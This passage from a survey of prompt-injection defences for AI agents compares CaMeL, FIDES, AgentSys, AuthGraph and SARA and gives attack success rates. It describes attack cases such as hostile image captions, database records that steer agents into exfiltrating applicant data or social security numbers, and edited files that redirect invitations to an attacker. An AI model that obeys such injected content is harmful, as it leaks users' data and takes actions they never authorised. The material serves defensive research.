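The agent graph helps to explain these results. The prompts left 92% of captions hostile and relied on the policy model to resist them. Paraphrasing rewrote the hostile captions, but a faithful paraphrase keeps the instructions in them. The consistency check replaced the captions. An image tuned to fool one captioner rarely fools a different model, so GPT-4o usually supplied a truthful caption. This required an extra model call for each image, and 70% of the web pages in the tests had more than ten images.

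An attacker who learns of the check can tune the image to fool GPT-4o instead. Wu and colleagues therefore treat 38%, the share of their self-captioning agent's captions that were hostile, as an upper limit on the attack success rate, which the agent would reach only if its policy model obeyed every hostile caption.

A better image could exceed this limit, as explained in the section on the agent graph. The limit also covers only attacks through the caption, but the policy model still receives the altered image in the screenshot, and that route alone succeeded in 10% of runs. If it also succeeded in 10% of the runs with harmless captions, the limit would be 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.10, or 44%.

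The actual ASR would probably be well below either limit. The same attack succeeded in 19% of runs against the agent that used GPT-4o's captions from the start, and the defended agent should behave much like it. If so, the check lowers the ASR from 31% to about 19% once the attacker switches images, a much smaller gain than the near-zero result suggests.

### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted content can't change

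The defences above try to weaken the edge between hostile content and the agent's choice of tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes that edge. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a version of Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a Python program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and extracts or summarises what the plan needs, but it can't call tools.

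For example, a user may ask an agent to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. The privileged model chooses the search, the summary step and the recipient without seeing the notes. A hostile sentence in the notes can't add another tool call, but it can still change the summary.

CaMeL therefore tracks the data as well. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter running the plan tags every value with a capability, which records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as an ordinary Python function checks the arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call.

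If the interpreter works correctly, CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which means the agent can make only the tool calls its plan allows. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't create a new branch. The guarantee assumes a trustworthy request, and a user who pastes in a stranger's text breaks that assumption. Protecting the data also depends on someone writing the right policies. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels through which information leaks indirectly.

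Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. They built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database record contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent followed their plans, but the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats such messages as its user's request. The notification agent's planner therefore treated the hostile instruction as trusted and added an email to the attacker.

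The paper that introduced multi-CaMeL proves that, under mild assumptions, control-flow integrity in each agent is not enough for any system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data. Multi-CaMeL addresses this by sending instructions and untrusted data separately between agents. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The flaw in protecting each agent separately was therefore real but rarely mattered in that benchmark. An attacker who targeted the messages between agents would probably succeed more often.

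Running CaMeL in each agent can still stop attacks that need to change one agent's plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this defence against the OMNI-LEAK attack, in which a database agent fetches social security numbers on a stranger's instructions, and the attack failed in all five trials. That is a small sample, but the design supports the result because the database agent's planner never sees the hostile text.

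### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

FIDES, which Cai and colleagues used as a comparison for NeuroTaint, takes a similar approach but lets the plan develop as the agent works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. Labels combine as in Denning's model. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both.

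Two rules then govern tool calls:

- A consequential action may run only if trusted data determined both the choice of tool and its arguments.
- A message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it.

Developers can relax the first rule for particular arguments, for instance by allowing untrusted text in a message's body but not in the recipient field.

FIDES stores untrusted results in variables so that one untrusted email does not make the agent's whole context untrusted. The planner sees only a variable's name and can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

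In some tasks, the planner's next step depends on the contents, such as when a user asks for a calendar event if an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer yes or no to whether the email contains a request, so the email contributes only one bit to the planner's decision. The quarantined model then extracts the details into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A hostile email can't make the planner call a different tool, but it can still cause a false calendar event.

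FIDES can formally guarantee explicit secrecy, which means that for any fixed sequence of steps, changing only the secret data doesn't change what an outsider can see. The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from which steps the agent chose.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner without the rules and 21 against FIDES without them. With the rules, no attack succeeded against either. The rules therefore provided the security, and the variables let the agent complete more tasks while following the rules. On average across the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of ordinary tasks, while the ordinary planner completed 42% with the rules and 84% without them.

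The perfect security result also depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and a field wrongly labelled as trusted would let an attack through.

### AgentSys: isolated memory

Wen and colleagues' AgentSys keeps raw tool output away from the main agent. Before calling a tool, the main agent lists the fields it wants back and their types, such as a name and an email address. A separate worker agent reads the output and returns only those fields, and AgentSys then discards the worker's context. Early injections are so effective because they persist, and this design is meant to prevent that.

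Before a worker calls a tool that changes something, a validator compares the call with the user's request. The validator receives a list of earlier calls but none of the raw output. If it refuses the call, a sanitiser removes text that looks like instructions and the worker tries again.

AgentSys narrows the edge between untrusted content and the main agent but doesn't remove it. The fixed code accepts any reply in valid JSON, a standard data format, and the requested fields and types only guide the worker. A text field can still carry a hostile instruction to the main agent, and the validator doesn't check the main agent's own tool calls.

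Even so, it cut the ASR on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini from 30.66% to 0.78%. Isolation alone, without the validator and sanitiser, cut it to 2.19%, but the agent then completed only 56.10% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.54% for the undefended agent. Adding the validator and sanitiser raised completion to 64.36%. With those two parts but no isolation, the ASR was 8.62%.

### AuthGraph: comparing permission with behaviour

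*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, May 2026) introduced AuthGraph, which lets the agent read untrusted content normally and compares two graphs to find tool calls that the user didn't authorise. A planner given only the user's request and the list of tools draws the authorisation graph, which sets out the expected tools and where each important argument may come from. A second model reads everything the agent read and draws a graph of what the agent did.

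In the AuthGraph paper's example, a user asks the agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference. A hostile hotel listing contains instructions to use a particular flight code and to open a web page to verify it. The authorisation graph has no step for opening that page, so AuthGraph blocks the call. A check on tool names alone would allow the flight booking, because booking a flight is an expected step. AuthGraph also requires the flight code to come from the flight search, and it blocks the booking because the code isn't in the search results.

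AuthGraph's guarantee covers the authorisation graph, which injected text can't influence because its planner never sees that text. This holds only while the original plan is enough. If a user asks the agent to reply to any urgent emails, the planner has to read the emails before it can plan the rest. An attacker can then influence the new part of the plan, although that part can use only tools from a list chosen in advance. AuthGraph also uses a language model to decide unclear cases, so not every decision follows fixed rules.

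Removing any one check made attacks much more likely to succeed. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 1% for the full system, 12% without the automatic block on unlisted tools, 18% without the check on where arguments came from, and 21% without the model's review of unexpected tools.

### The cost in completed tasks

The table shows results for the four defences on AgentDojo. The rates for CaMeL come from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), which tested many defences on the same tasks. The other rates come from the papers that introduced each defence. The studies used different attacks, so the attack success rates aren't directly comparable.

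| Defence and model | ASR, without → with | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 0.1% | 72.5% → 40.9% |
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33.3% → 0.3% | 87.7% → 71.7% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 152 successful attacks → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| AgentSys, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 0.8% | 63.5% → 64.4% |
| AuthGraph, GPT-4o-mini | 17% → 1% | 73% → 69% |
| AuthGraph, GPT-4o | 40% → 1% | 79% → 76% |

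CaMeL and FIDES give the strongest guarantees but reduce task completion the most. The size of the reduction is uncertain. For CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, Wen and colleagues measured a completion rate of 30% and the AuthGraph paper reported 48%, against the 41% in the table. The reduction is smaller with stronger models. CaMeL's developers reported that OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. With FIDES, completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68% when o1, a reasoning model, replaced GPT-4o. Both defences require a model to plan with data it can't see, and newer models should be better at that.

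A planner that never sees the data can't solve every task, however well it plans, because some tasks depend on what the agent finds. It can solve only tasks that Costa and colleagues call data-independent, meaning that one sequence of tool calls and a final answer would solve the task whatever the data turned out to be. By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, 43% of its messaging tasks and 44% of its banking tasks depend on the data.

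On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more tasks of this kind, defences built around GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent. The AuthGraph paper found that CaMeL completed none of the tasks with GPT-4o-mini, while *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* measured 25.3% with the same model. Differences in CaMeL's setup may explain the gap, but both results are well below the 50% to 65% that undefended agents completed. AuthGraph completed 37% with GPT-4o-mini and 51% with GPT-4o, close to the 53% that GPT-4o completed undefended.

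*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes a check just before a tool call takes effect. Its system, SARA, lets untrusted content suggest an action, but the action needs support from the user's request and from earlier authorised calls. A value that first appeared in a hostile instruction can't gain authority by appearing again later. Across two models and two benchmarks, SARA reduced task completion by 6 to 12 points, while CaMeL reduced it by 16 to 40. AttriGuard, the shadow-run defence described earlier, fell between them. SARA's ASR was at most 0.63% and CaMeL's at most 0.28%. SARA's flexibility comes without a firm guarantee, because a language model judges whether the support is sufficient.

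### Tests with attackers who adapt

A low attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how a defence will fare against an attacker who knows it. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work by Nasr and colleagues on twelve defences that mostly rely on a model to recognise or ignore hostile text. Most had reported ASRs near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Narisetty and colleagues argue that researchers have also tested defences outside the model, such as CaMeL and FIDES, mainly on fixed attacks.

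They ran an adaptive test on Progent, the permission checker described earlier. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The figures are averages over three runs.

| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

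The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one overall. The office tasks are no test of Progent, because no attack worked there even without it. Across the other tasks, the average attack success rate falls from 38.7% without a defence to 6.4% with Progent under the standard attack and 4.0% under the adaptive one.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the standard attack instead, so a lower rate means the adaptive attack was not the best one available. In messaging, the real risk is at least 10.8%, the rate under the standard attack. The test also covered only eight user tasks in each setting. The three runs agreed closely, but they repeated the same tasks, so they can't show how Progent would do on others.

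In this test, Progent also reduced the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. Runs with Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

*AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks instead of replaying a fixed set. It reports success rates below 10% for both kinds of attack against CaMeL and a similar defence, DRIFT. Generated attacks aren't always stronger than fixed ones. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, they succeeded 34.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% for the fixed attacks.

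Narisetty and colleagues suggest that a fixed rule is harder to beat than a model that tries to recognise attacks, because an attacker who persuades the agent must still achieve the goal through actions the rule allows. Their results are consistent with this, but they didn't test an attack designed to use only permitted actions.

### Hostile data inside an authorised plan

Such an attack doesn't need to change the plan. In an example from the AuthGraph paper, a user asks an agent to invite Alice to a code repository and says that her details are in a file. An attacker has edited the file to include an instruction to invite a different address. The agent reads the file and sends an invitation as planned, but it invites the attacker instead of Alice.

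Wang and colleagues show why AuthGraph can't detect this. It represents a run as a sequence of tools and the sources of their arguments. The honest and attacked runs are identical in those terms, so any detector that uses only that information must classify them the same way. Wang and colleagues treat such cases as the user's decision to trust the file and exclude them from AuthGraph's results, including two successful attacks in a sample of 60. That is a reasonable limit on AuthGraph's scope, but the user has still given a stranger access to the repository.

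*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured how much of this risk remains under CaMeL. The attacks supplied false data instead of new instructions and succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence. Separating the two models lowered the success rate only to 25.0%, because the quarantined model still sometimes extracted the attacker's value. CaMeL's normal data policies lowered it slightly further, to 23.1%. A strict version, which also tracked indirect influence, stopped every attack. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real applications than for a benchmark.

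Strict rules can also block what the user wants. A rule that untrusted text may never determine a recipient would protect the repository but also prevent the agent from inviting Alice when her address appears only in the file. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such an action. Narisetty and colleagues warn that users grow tired of approving requests and that attackers can try to deceive users too.

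A misleading answer may involve no suspicious tool call. Costa and colleagues describe an email that instructs the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The agent follows its plan and sends that summary to the right person. FIDES could require the text of every message to be trusted, but then it couldn't send a summary of a stranger's email. CaMeL's developers and the AuthGraph paper both explicitly exclude attacks that only change text.

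The final sink in these attacks is the reader, so a check on tool calls has nothing to block. The component that reads the untrusted content matters more, as does any independent evidence that a later component can consult, such as the original source that Wang and Mannby gave their aggregators.
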